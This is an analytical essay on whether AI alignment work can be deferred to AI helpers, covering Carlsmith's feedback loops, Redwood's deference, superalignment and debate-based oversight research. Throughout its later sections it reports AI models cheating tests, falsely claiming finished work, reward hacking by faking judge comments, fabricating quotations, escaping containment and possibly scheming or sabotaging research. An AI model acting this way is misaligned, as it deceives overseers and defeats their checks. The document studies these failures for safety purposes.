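This plan still requires things that developers may not have. The project must already be ahead of its competitors, and it must control who has access to the assistants, which is another reason not to put off securing the weights. The project can give up only some capability for safety, because its competitors are still working. The plan also depends moderately on the good judgement of the people in charge.

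In Dai's account, the assistants prepare the way for a more lasting solution, such as an AI aligned with human values that can safely act by itself. Someone still has to choose that solution and achieve it. The assistants can also do capabilities research, so a bigger lead makes people safer only if the project uses it for safety work.

Dai contrasted this with a world in which the major powers agree to limit AI, so that researchers can take their time while everyone else uses limited systems to cure diseases and solve other practical problems. That scenario requires strong global coordination, but no project needs to have a lead. If several developers are equally advanced and their governments will not coordinate, neither scenario applies.

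### Whether the choice of values can wait

Bostrom gave a reason to postpone deciding what values a powerful AI should serve. According to a reader's 2020 summary of his book *Superintelligence*, he argued that superintelligence, or even moderately enhanced human intelligence, would be better than today's thinkers at answering fundamental questions in philosophy, so people could leave many of those questions until then. Carlsmith gives a reason for caution in his essay on automating alignment research. He thinks work resembling philosophy or futurism is harder to evaluate than experimental work, and that people have a worse record at it.

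Developers can't postpone the question entirely. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of an AI instructed to obey both the US Constitution and the President. It needs a way to decide what to do if the President gives an order that might be unconstitutional. An AI helper that will advise people or act for them already needs some answers of this kind.

Thomas Cederborg, with Chi Nguyen's help, argues in *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)* that the larger question is also urgent. An alignment target is the goal or set of values that developers try to give an AI. Cederborg is concerned with targets for a "sovereign AI", one powerful enough to act in the world without direct human control. To analyse a target, one assumes that a project succeeds in giving the AI that target and asks what would happen next.

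Cederborg's main example is a version of Coherent Extrapolated Volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. In this version, delegates represent people's extrapolated wishes and negotiate in a kind of parliament. Cederborg found that the negotiating rules give extra influence to anyone who values hurting other people for its own sake, and the most to those who want to do the most harm. Presumably the other delegates would concede a lot to prevent that harm.

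The rules come from Bostrom's proposal for one person unsure which ethical theory is right. They cause no trouble in that case, because ethical theories rarely include harming other theories as a goal. But among billions of people, some do want to hurt others. According to Cederborg's *A short summary of what I have been posting about*, nobody noticed the flaw for more than a decade.

One common plan would leave all such analysis until later. Developers would first build an AI that follows instructions and use it to shut down rival projects, then take as long as they liked to think about values. Cederborg replies that this removes only the pressure from outside. If a coalition of governments that are normally adversaries controls the AI, some of them may want to launch a sovereign AI before the coalition breaks up or before an election, and a leader may want to settle the matter before leaving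 office. If the public decides by vote, a majority that sees its support shrinking may launch its preferred design while it still can. Whoever launched the AI would use the target that looked best at the time, including any flaws nobody had found.

Cederborg also doubts that AI assistants can take over the analysis without influencing the answer. To help people achieve "what we want", an assistant needs a way to handle disagreements between them, including disagreements about how to handle disagreements. Developers who build in a rule for this have already made part of the decision, but without one the assistant may not be much help with the hardest part. He accepts that a carefully built assistant could speed up the work somewhat, but he doesn't expect it to make today's work unnecessary.

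The point about pressure from inside is convincing, and it weakens any plan that assumes halting rival projects would give unlimited time. But the full argument depends on a long chain of events. Someone must build an AI that can stop all rivals, then hurry to launch a sovereign AI, then succeed in giving it a flawed target. The flaw must also be one that people could find by starting now, but that those in charge would miss even with much better AI to help them. The decade that passed before anyone found the flaw Cederborg describes is only weak evidence for this last step, because hardly anyone was looking. He says that no research project is dedicated to the subject. Seth Herd similarly said in a comment on Juggins (2025), *How to specify an alignment target*, that the topic had fallen out of favour as people concentrated on current AI. A capable AI assistant asked to look for ways to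 exploit the negotiating rules might have found the problem quickly.

Some people reply that nobody should build a sovereign AI at all. That is a good reason not to launch one, but the analysis is still needed unless everyone who could build one agrees.

Cederborg's case for a small amount of early work is much stronger than his case for making it a priority. An analyst can be useful without finding a good target, because showing that a popular proposal would lead to a specific disaster might be enough to make part of an impatient majority hesitate. This takes little work, and it leaves the search for a good target to people with better help.

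### Work on systems that nobody builds

A lot of early work may never apply to anything. Ord's estimate that specific research is worth ten times as much later gives a rough way to weigh this. Suppose an hour of work on a problem is worth *k* times as much later as it is now, and the chance that people will still be able to do it later is *q*. Waiting is better if

*qk* > 1.

If *k* is ten, this holds whenever *q* is above 10%. So even someone who thinks dangerous AI will probably arrive first should leave many problems until later.

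The factor of ten is the weak point. Ord gave four reasons for it: early researchers may work on the wrong risk, approach it in the wrong way, do what others would have done anyway, or lack tools that people will build later. The first two come largely from uncertainty about a distant threat, which shrinks once researchers have similar systems to study. The lack of tools is still a good reason to wait, and AI helpers could make it a much stronger one. But a researcher can't save this year's hours for later, so deferring a problem helps only if she has a better one to work on now.

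Only some of the early work on Friendly AI dated badly. When Yudkowsky described design features for a benevolent AI in 2001, he could not know that developers would build the leading systems of the 2020s from neural networks, which have no component where a developer can write in a goal. Karnofsky's Facebook comparison seems fair for much of that design work. But MIRI's warning about faked benevolence did not depend on any particular design, and developers still have to take it into account when they test today's models.

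## Whether the helper must already be aligned

Alignment may itself be one of the problems that people have to solve before any AI helper is safe to use. If so, deferral is circular, because people would need an aligned AI before they could ask an AI how to align one. The circularity objection has two premises:

1. Only a very capable AI can help much with alignment.
2. An AI that capable is dangerous unless it is already aligned.

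So people have to align the first useful helper without its help.

*The Compendium* (2024), in which Connor Leahy, Gabriel Alfour and colleagues argue at length that AI could cause human extinction, calls leaving alignment to later AIs an "ordering error" and complains that the plan "never pays the cost of alignment". They object that the plan assumes someone solves alignment at some point, without explaining how, except that the unaligned AIs will help.

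Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, draw a more radical conclusion. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), their 2025 book presents loss of control as the default outcome of building superhuman AI. In early 2024, according to a statement quoted in Joe Carlsmith's essay *AI for AI safety* (2025), both thought humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence. They thought people should first make humans smarter, for instance by "uploading" (running a detailed copy of someone's brain on a computer), and let the smarter humans work out alignment.

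Human enhancement also leaves the problem until later, but the better help comes from people. It is attractive because enhanced humans might have human values by default, whereas developers have to learn how to give those values to an AI. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith supports careful work on enhancement but worries that it would take too long unless the world held AI back for a long time. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who are governance researchers at MIRI, want the world to do this. Their *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a halt to dangerous advances that would let people keep the safe AI they already have.

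*Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* rejects the plan without relying on either premise. It argues that companies that hand alignment to slightly superhuman AI are admitting the problem may be too hard for them, then betting on a method nobody has ever used. This describes the risk fairly, but nobody has ever aligned a superintelligence by human effort alone either, so the method's novelty doesn't show which approach is worse.

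The circularity objection depends on how two levels of capability compare. Let *H* be the lowest level at which AI can greatly help with alignment, and *D* the lowest level at which it could overpower people despite their precautions. The objection holds only if *H* is at least as high as *D*. If *H* is lower, AI can greatly help before anyone has to rely on its good intentions.

People can get work out of a helper they don't trust. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky compares people to an eight-year-old who has to hire someone to run a company. The child could limit what the new employee knows or has authority to do. The child could also have the candidates criticise one another, and then find the best one by checking only some basic facts. Mutual criticism works less well if the candidates share a blind spot or cooperate, and copies of one AI model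 might do both.

### Two feedback loops

Carlsmith's essay is the fullest reply to the objection. It uses a deliberately simple picture in which a single number measures an AI's capability. The capability frontier is the capability of the most powerful AI built so far, and the safety range is the highest capability that developers know how to make safe. Developers avoid disaster as long as the frontier stays within the safety range.

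In one feedback loop, developers use a capable AI for research on more capable AI. This speeds up the research and produces a system that is a better researcher than the last one. The frontier therefore rises more and more quickly, and in the bad case it exceeds the safety range before people can react.

The other loop extends the safety range. Developers give safety work to an AI they can already use safely. They use the results to learn how to make a somewhat more capable AI safe, and that AI then does the safety work better. Carlsmith's strategy is to keep this loop ahead of the capabilities loop, or to use it for capability restraint, his term for slowing or stopping the development of more capable AI for the sake of safety.

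Alignment research is the most important work for the helpers in this picture, but they could also prove that important software has no security holes, watch for rogue AIs, or forecast the risks of a new system. They could negotiate between rival developers and design ways to verify that each side keeps a deal. Carlsmith notes that helping with coordination may take less capability than alignment research. That weakens the objection's first premise, since an AI too weak to do original work on alignment might still make the world safer for the AIs that can.

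Carlsmith thinks giving up now on using AI labour for safety work would be extremely foolish. If thousands of fast AI researchers work on capabilities while slow and scarce humans do all the safety work, the humans will probably run out of time, unless the problem is easy or people greatly restrain capabilities development. This is a good argument for trying, but it doesn't show that the attempt will work, and Carlsmith says that restraint remains extremely important even if the attempt succeeds.

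Some critics doubt that safety research has a feedback loop like the one in capabilities research. There is no obvious reason why AI should speed up safety research more than capabilities research, and there may be at least as much safety work to do. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to use their best models to build better ones, whereas they would have to keep making a deliberate choice to use them for safety research.

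A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose that, at human speed, dangerous AI is *c* years of work away and the necessary safety work would take *s* years. AI then makes capabilities research *m* times as fast and safety research *n* times as fast. Safety finishes first only if

*s*/*n* < *c*/*m*.

If AI speeds up capabilities research and safety research by the same factor, the order in which they finish stays the same. For example, if dangerous AI is ten years away and the safety work needs 20, a tenfold speed-up of both cuts these to one year and two, so dangerous AI still arrives first. Using AI to speed up research helps only if people give safety research more of the AI labour or hold capabilities research back.

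Carlsmith acknowledges that if developers stop at a certain level of capability, the safety loop can't benefit from more capable helpers either, so the feedback stalls. But existing helpers can keep working. Ten thousand copies of an expert-level AI, each working at fifty times human speed, would do more than 80,000 researcher-years of work in two months. The critics are probably right that the safety loop won't be faster by default, but it may not need to be if developers can stop at a level where such helpers exist and are still safe to use.

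### The useful period and how it can fail

The useful period is when AI can greatly help with safety but cannot yet overpower people. Carlsmith calls this range of capability the "sweet spot". It lies between *H* and *D*, and people can move both ends. Better security raises *D*, because an AI that could take over a careless company's servers may be unable to take over well-defended ones. Weaker security lowers *D*. The agents that Bengio described in 2026, which escaped their containment to cheat, suggest that precautions can fail earlier than developers expect.

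By the time AI can help enough, it may already be able to overpower people, which would leave no useful period at all. Carlsmith doesn't claim to have refuted this circularity objection, but two things count against it. First, present models already do some useful work. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, reports that automated researchers significantly reduced measurable failures such as deception and sycophancy. Second, Carlsmith expects in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that an AI capable of escaping human control would also be capable of alignment research at the level of the best human experts, so someone would probably have an AI with the necessary research ability for at least a while before control was lost.

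Neither point settles the matter. Reducing failures that a benchmark already measures is much easier than working out how to align a superintelligence. An AI might also become good enough at hacking and persuasion to be dangerous before it is any good at alignment research, in which case *D* comes first. Measuring capability on a single scale hides this possibility, though Carlsmith mentions it in a footnote.

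The useful period may also exist but be too short. If the frontier rises at speed *v*, the period lasts roughly

(*D* − *H*)/*v*,

so a frontier that moves three times as fast leaves a third of the time. Someone who wants a longer period can raise *D* through better precautions, lower *H* by learning to get more out of weaker AIs, or lower *v* through restraint. Carlsmith thinks restraint may do more good inside the useful period than before it, because AI can then use the extra time.

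Even if the period is long enough, developers may fail to get excellent alignment research from an AI that could do it. They may not recognise excellent research when they see it. They may have too little to train the AI on, since alignment is a young field with few experts and few examples of good work. Or they may neglect the tedious engineering needed to make an AI good at a particular job. A helper might also deliberately withhold or sabotage the work. Anthropic considers this worth addressing soon because the models that first automate much of AI research would also take on the first alignment projects that people depend on.

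AI can still help beyond *D*, but there it has the means to overpower people, so they are safe only if it chooses not to. Carlsmith calls this the "spicy zone", and he expects that limiting what an AI can do won't be enough by itself to make a superintelligence safe. He therefore accepts the second premise of the circularity objection for the most powerful systems, but he disputes that people have to reach that level of capability before AI can help them.

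### Wentworth's criticism

In comments on Carlsmith's essay, the alignment researcher John Wentworth said the framework gave him a feeling of "fake thinking". He thought Carlsmith had described people's current worries well, but that those worries owe a lot to social dynamics and may have little to do with what will go wrong with future AIs.

Carlsmith agreed that his essay risked relying too much on the existing debate and asked which considerations it had missed or got wrong. That is a reasonable question, since a list drawn from other people's views can still be correct. In his other reply, Wentworth accepted a single scale of capability as a simplification but had more trouble with the safety range. It might mean the most capable AI that a company could deploy safely if it did everything right, or the most capable one that a real company, with its ordinary failures of communication, would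 deploy safely. Wentworth said that no company of more than about ten people has ever done everything right in a new field.

He also asked whose safety range and whose frontier Carlsmith meant, since different developers have different ones and humanity's survival depends on all of them. He saw no reason to treat the frontier and the safety range as separate quantities, because they are far from independent.

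Carlsmith answered that his previous essay had discussed rival developers and the gap between what a company can do and what it would do. He had left both out to keep the model simple, and he found it natural to say that risk rises with the frontier and that safety has to keep up. This is a fair defence of a toy model, but two of Wentworth's complaints affect how long the useful period lasts. A developer with excellent security may still be in that period when a careless rival builds an equally capable AI that can escape, which ends the period for everyone, whatever the careful developer has learned. The relevant *D* is therefore that of the least careful developer with a capable enough system, and the relevant safety range is the one that people will achieve under pressure.

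### Handing over one step at a time

Even if people can use AI before it is dangerous, they still have to get from there to a superintelligence they can trust. The usual answer is to do it in steps. People align an AI about as capable as they are, that AI helps align a somewhat more capable one, and so on. This way, neither people nor AIs ever have to align something vastly more intelligent than themselves.

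Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, proposed this in a March 2022 post on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. He called it "a minimal viable product for alignment", borrowing a term for the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. He thought a complete solution might be beyond human ability, and that people could aim instead for an AI just aligned enough to speed up alignment research. It would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many more ideas. It would not need access to the open internet. It wouldn't even have to reveal everything it knew, as long as some of what it revealed was useful.

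Leike was also optimistic because he believed that judging work is easier than producing it for many tasks, including alignment research, a view he repeated to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. If people can pick the best of a million proposals, the AI that wrote them can be unreliable. He saw a drawback in his plan, because an AI able to speed up alignment research would probably be able to speed up other AI research at least as much. But he expected other AI research to become automated anyway, so he doubted that his plan would make the problem worse.

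*Can we safely automate alignment research* argues for building a human-level alignment researcher before trying anything more ambitious. Building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. So if people could build the superintelligence by themselves, they could also build the researcher, and then have its help with the rest. If they couldn't build the superintelligence alone, the researcher might be the only way to do it. Carlsmith adds that such an AI doesn't have to replace its human colleagues, who might still check its work and step in only when they find something wrong.

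This shows that the human-level researcher is easier to align, but not that people can align it. *The Compendium*'s complaint applies here because someone has to align the first AI in the series.

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team, led by Jan Leike and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. AXRP's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) summed up the approach as building a trustworthy human-level AI researcher and using it to solve the rest. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, but people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received it.

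To align the first automated researcher, OpenAI proposed three kinds of work. AI assistants would help people judge answers too difficult to judge alone, and the researcher would be trained on those judgments. OpenAI would also automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the network. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them. OpenAI admitted that the plan relied on assumptions that might fail in future, such as that models cannot detect and undermine their supervision during training.

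The superalignment plan therefore requires human work at the start. It defers the alignment of superintelligence, but people must try to align the first automated researcher now. Whether that is enough depends on how well methods carry over from one model to the next. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* expects future systems to be largely scaled-up versions of current ones. If so, today's models are useful for testing safety methods, and there is reason to doubt any method that shows no sign of working on them.

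### When people could let go

For a while, people can contain the helpers and check their work, but later the helpers will be too capable to contain and too fast for people to check. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* examines what would have to be true before people let AIs do virtually all the work of building safe successors, managing outside dangers and deciding strategy.

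The AIs must not secretly work against the people who rely on them. They must also try hard at open-ended work that nobody can check effectively, including work close to philosophy, and do it well. For this they need good judgement in areas where they rarely find out whether they were right. They also have to stay "corrigible", meaning they continue to accept correction from some group of people or an institution that people run.

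Redwood would hand the work over to AIs only slightly more capable than it requires, which probably means no smarter than top human experts. Such AIs are easier to oversee and less likely to be scheming. They might still run more than thirty times as fast as people, so waiting for smarter ones would gain little and add risk.

If each generation of AI has a 95% chance of producing a successor as trustworthy as itself, and one failure ruins everything, the chance of getting through twenty generations is only about 36%. Redwood hopes that trustworthiness tends to improve from one generation to the next, because a well-meaning and sensible AI would notice its own flaws, ask for help with them, and try to build a successor with fewer. Redwood calls the set of AIs good enough for this the "Basin of Good Deference".

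A simple model shows the difference. Let *e* stand for the flaws in one generation. The next generation inherits a fraction *r* of them and adds *d* new ones, so it has

*re* + *d*

flaws. If *r* is a half and *d* is one, the number settles down to two, however many generations follow. If *r* is above one, the flaws grow with every generation. The first AI therefore doesn't have to be perfect, but it and its successors each have to pass on fewer flaws than they have themselves.

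Redwood Research is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but says it is unclear how the basin works or how hard it is to reach. There is little evidence, because nobody has yet let a series of AIs align their own successors without human help. An AI is also most likely to pass on the flaws it can't see in itself.

At each later step, the current generation has to understand its successor well enough to tell whether it is trustworthy, and it needs time to do so before competition forces the next step. Redwood calls the extra effort a tax on progress. It could be negligible, or keeping a new generation trustworthy might take ten times as much effort as making it more capable. A project can make a large extra effort only if it is well ahead of its rivals or if its AIs can gain it more time, for example by helping to arrange an agreement to slow down.

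Redwood tentatively estimates that, if the initial handover goes well, well-chosen AIs would have a more than 90% chance of managing all this with a lead of perhaps a month. But it says that a rushed handover would pose huge risks, and it would much prefer more time.

The circularity objection is right once people have handed over all control. They can no longer stop the AIs, so the AIs must already be aligned well enough to act without supervision. Deferral avoids the circularity only if contained and supervised AIs do much of the work needed to reach that level of alignment. People can also hand over one kind of task at a time. If the AIs are trustworthy researchers but poor strategists, for instance, people can keep making the strategic decisions until a later generation of AIs is better at strategy.

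This circularity also limits how much people can leave undone today. On the Alignment Forum's page for *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a commenter replying to Leike agreed that early AI systems could help a great deal and might make much of the commenter's own research irrelevant. But the commenter thought it still mattered to do alignment research in advance, because delegation can fail in many ways. They described making sure that early AIs produce good alignment research as "comparably important" to doing the research oneself. The two overlap, because people who have done a lot of alignment research are in a better position to automate it.

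## Whether people can judge the help they get

Karnofsky expected people to be able to check a tool's advice because the tool would show its reasoning. Today's AI helpers show plenty of reasoning, along with code, graphs and finished papers, but that reasoning is little use to a reader who can't tell whether it is sound. A developer who can't tell may end up training the helper to write arguments that only look sound.

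This can happen even if the helper has no hidden aims. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith describes AIs that play to their evaluators' biases, and AIs that cheat, for instance by bypassing the automatic checks on their code. Sometimes the evaluators don't know how to judge the work.

### Crisp tasks and fuzzy ones

How much of this people can catch depends on the task. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether the work meets them. Writing the code for an alignment experiment is mostly crisp. A fuzzy task has no such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result.

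Many fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. Nobody can say exactly what makes the write-up of an experiment clear, but most readers can recognise a clear one. The problem is with tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, which *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". For example, researchers may train a small model to deceive people and then have to decide what its behaviour reveals about a far more capable model. If most experts make the same mistake on a question like this, asking more of them won't help.

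Crisp tasks often contain fuzzy ones. An AI that searches a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviour to look for, what situations to set up and how to interpret ambiguous responses. Each choice is small, but together they determine what the search can find.

Capabilities researchers have an easier time because they can usually measure what they want. They train a model, run a benchmark, adjust the training and try again. Alignment researchers want to know whether a powerful AI would do serious harm if it had the chance, and they can't safely give it the chance and watch. So they rely on proxies, such as honesty tests, probes of the network's internals and experiments on weaker models, and must judge how much the proxies reveal.

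Capabilities researchers can also recover from their mistakes more easily. If a training run fails, they lose time and money but can start another, whereas a mistake in the safety case for a dangerous system may leave nobody able to try again. Bowkis and colleagues compare this with the history of physics. For decades, nineteenth-century physicists widely and wrongly believed in the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced them to abandon it. Alignment researchers could discover their error by deploying a misaligned AI.

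### How honest research can produce a wrong safety assessment

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, consider a programme in which people and one generation of AI do the research needed to align the next. They assume that the AIs are not scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. They also set aside the possibility that nobody finds a way to align the next model, since people would then at least know that they had failed. Their concern is that everyone may wrongly believe they have succeeded. The argument runs as follows:

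1. The programme has to produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is scheming. The estimate must be accurate as well as low.
2. Producing it involves hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, especially judging what the proxies show about alignment and combining many pieces of related evidence.
3. The research will therefore contain systematic errors that nobody notices, whether people do it or AIs trained on human judgements.
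4. The errors will be harder to find in the AIs' work than in people's.
5. Developers can't count on later results to expose the errors, because an assessment that is too optimistic may lead them to deploy a misaligned AI first.

So the AIs have to do these tasks well the first time. Training them on human approval won't achieve this, because approval is a poor guide here to whether the work is correct.

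The first of five reasons for the fourth premise is optimisation pressure. Developers train AIs to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones people miss. AIs may also make mistakes that no person would make, and reviewers don't look for those. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that puts a test for scheming in a file with "scheming_test" in its name, which reveals the test to the model being tested.

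Third, copies of one model share the same training and blind spots, so their errors are more closely related than those of different human researchers. Fourth, they can produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry, and nobody can keep track of which results depend on which. Finally, the solution to aligning a superintelligence may rest on concepts or arguments that people can't follow at all.

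Current models already overstate what they have done. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures showing that, on coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Impossible tasks are an extreme case, and anyone who runs the code can catch such false claims. But Ryan Greenblatt describes similar behaviour in ordinary use in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. In his experience, AIs oversell their work, fail to mention problems and stop early while claiming to be done, mostly on larger and harder tasks. Alignment research has many tasks like that, and often the AI's claims about them can't be checked by running code.

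People who know all this might trust research done by AI less. They would be less likely to deploy a misaligned model by mistake, but they would also get much less from the helpers, which weakens the third premise of the case for deferral, that AI will do alignment work far faster. But a company racing its competitors has a strong reason not to discount favorable findings about its next model. The argument is therefore most worrying for developers in a hurry, while patient ones are more likely to end up with a lot of research they don't dare rely on.

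### Ten tests with the same flaw

A safety assessment can be badly wrong even if every study behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next model isn't scheming. Together they look very reassuring, but if all ten rely on the same false theory of why models behave as they do, the evidence from all of them fails.

Some invented numbers illustrate how much this matters. Suppose a misaligned model has a 10% chance of passing any one of ten tests. If the tests are independent, its chance of passing all ten is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that the tests share a flaw that lets every misaligned model through, perhaps because the model can tell when people are testing it and behaves well until they stop. The chance of passing all ten becomes

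0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.05,

which is 500 million times as high.

More tests of the same kind would hardly help. Two tests would have brought the figure to about 6%, so the other eight lowered it by only one percentage point. Adding one test that doesn't share the flaw, and that a misaligned model also has a 10% chance of passing, would cut the figure from 5% to about 0.5%. AI helpers can easily produce ten thousand similar tests, but a few tests that would fail for different reasons are more useful.

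The 5% is the hardest number to get, because nobody can measure the chance of a flaw that nobody has thought of. Someone has to estimate it, which is a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task. Bowkis and colleagues consider having an AI pick out a few key papers, so that people have fewer connections to keep track of. But people would then depend on the AI's judgement about which papers matter.

### Checking the work and checking where it came from

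People often accept work that they couldn't fully check themselves. To judge whether a string theory textbook is accurate, a reader can try to follow the physics or find out who wrote and reviewed the book. Carlsmith calls the first approach output-focused evaluation and the second process-focused, and notes that most real evaluation mixes them. For example, a manager may be able to catch an employee's honest programming mistakes but not bugs he hid on purpose. Her review is good enough if she also has good reason to think he isn't hiding any.

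With an AI, checking the process means studying how it behaves in a wide range of situations and looking inside the network for signs of what it is trying to do. This partly answers two of the objections, because people with strong evidence that a helper is doing its best don't have to follow every argument it makes or read everything it writes. But the evidence comes from the same sort of behavioural tests and internal probes that Bowkis and colleagues call proxies, so someone still has to judge what it shows. An honest helper can also be wrong, and many copies of it can make the same mistake.

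Carlsmith's larger reply is about which work to automate first. In some research, people try to improve a number, such as how often a model cheats. Other research resembles ordinary science, in which people design experiments, interpret the results and test their interpretations with more experiments. He thinks people have a good record of evaluating both kinds but do worse with what he calls conceptual research, which resembles philosophy or futurism and where no experiment or proof can settle the matter. Some alignment research is conceptual, such as identifying new threats and devising overall strategies.

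This is why he would start with experimental alignment research and use it to help automate the rest. Experiments on AI models can run at computer speed, with good access to the models' behaviour and internals, and they often need much less computing power than capabilities experiments. The automated researchers could then test and improve the evaluation methods.

Commercial demand may also help. Companies want AI to design products, choose business strategies and do biology, where good work is also hard for people to recognise, so a lot of money will go into finding ways to judge it. Carlsmith warns that the solutions may come too late, because developers may automate AI research first and leave biology until their systems are far more dangerous.

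Starting with experiments is a good answer to the claim that alignment research as a whole is too fuzzy to delegate. But someone still has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of the risk, which is the task that worries Bowkis and colleagues most. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build a trustworthy automated researcher without major conceptual advances, but he accepts that the safety case for it would be partly conceptual because it requires such an estimate. People could make the estimate themselves for the first such AI, whose abilities would still be close to theirs, but they would find it much harder for a long series of ever more capable successors.

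### Training on work that people can check

People may not have to judge the hardest tasks. Developers could train an AI on tasks they can check and hope that the skill carries over to tasks they can't. Carlsmith describes a way to test this. Suppose people can evaluate physics problems of difficulty one and two but not three. They train an AI on the first level and see how well it does on the second. If it does well, that is some evidence that training on the second level would prepare it for the third.

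This approach deals directly with optimisation pressure, because developers never reward the AI for pleasing them on questions they judge badly. But AI models' skill at writing, a fuzzy task, is weaker evidence than it may seem that training on crisp tasks carries over to fuzzy ones. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people judge writing well and could train the models on it directly.

They also doubt that developers can find the right tasks to train on. For example, the real task might be to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. Nobody can grade that reliably, so developers instead train the AI to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests don't measure honesty well, the AI becomes good at predicting the results of bad tests, and nobody can check whether it has learned anything better unless they can judge the real task. This training also doesn't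 make the helpers' errors any less alike, since every copy learns from the same substitute task.

A detailed theory of how training generalises would help. So would a better way to judge the real task, which is the goal of scalable oversight.

### Using AI to help people judge AI

Scalable oversight means using AI to help people supervise work that they couldn't judge well alone. One method is to break a hard question into easier ones, have people or trusted AIs answer those, and combine the answers. Another is debate, in which two AIs argue for different answers, each tries to expose flaws in the other's case, and a less capable judge decides who is right. Proponents hope that a true claim is easier to defend than a false one. Geoffrey Irving, who proposed debate in 2018 with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, also co-wrote *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* with three other researchers.

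Carlsmith doubts that such methods can close a very wide gap. A crowd of average online workers would probably fail to evaluate new research in string theory, however well someone divided up the work and however many debates they heard. But the first automated alignment researchers only have to match top human experts, so human experts would have a much narrower gap to close.

The best recent result for debate comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, with rewards decided by a weaker model that never saw the correct answers. Without debate, the stronger model learned to fool the judge by inserting comments made to look like the judge's. By 30% of the way through training, it was doing this about 90% of the time. Its rewards kept rising while its answers got worse.

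In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that received more reward whenever the judge rejected a solution. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly, and it didn't fall with further training. The stability matters more than the small gain of two points, because on a task with no known answers developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and they should stop training.

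Debate also created a new way to cheat. In early experiments the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words, which may be too few to explain a subtle mistake. They think that without restrictions like this, the critic will probably fool the judge by default. When they made the judge weaker still, the critic invented quotations from the solution it was attacking.

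Whether debate helps seems to depend a lot on the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate with five pairs of models on programming problems and abstract puzzles. It clearly helped in three pairs, where judges became less likely to accept wrong answers, and did nothing in the other two. In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. Where debate failed, judges tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. A single criticism helped almost as much as a full debate. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but before relying on a judge, developers could test whether the critic is better at telling right answers from wrong ones and whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

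Weak judges may do better with formats other than debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to defeat each other. The weakest judges did about 6% better than with debate, while stronger judges did about 3% worse.

People judge differently from small AI models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about scientific and technical subjects that few of them knew well, and arranged for about half to start with a false belief. Reading a debate between two AIs raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but hearing one AI argue for one answer didn't help. Results for AI judges were mixed: GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, for example, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%,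 though that drop may be due to chance.

The direction of the effect is encouraging, but with only two answers to choose from, 57.6% is not far above guessing. Groups of people did better, reaching 65.3% with weighted voting. Both figures are far too low for deciding whether to deploy a dangerous system. The contrast with AI judges is also awkward for developers, because training requires far more judgements than people can supply.

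Human judges can be manipulated as well. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read an AI debate about a detective story with a known culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick such as jargon, padding or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was accusing the right person. The study was too small to show which tricks worked. It also included only tricks that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so a randomly chosen trick would probably have less effect. But training a model to win debates would also select for tricks that work.

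These results suggest that a second AI can offset some of the optimisation pressure towards convincing errors, and may point out a strange mistake that a human reviewer would miss. They provide little evidence about the fuzziest tasks, because every experiment used questions with known answers. Without those answers, the researchers couldn't have counted the judges' mistakes.

Shared errors remain the biggest gap, because copies of one model may have the same blind spots. According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing methods also have no good way to combine the answers to a question's parts when those answers are uncertain and related. Debate treats a claim as a chain of deductions, but a safety assessment is more like the ten tests above, and a judge could assess every part correctly and still be far too confident in the overall conclusion.

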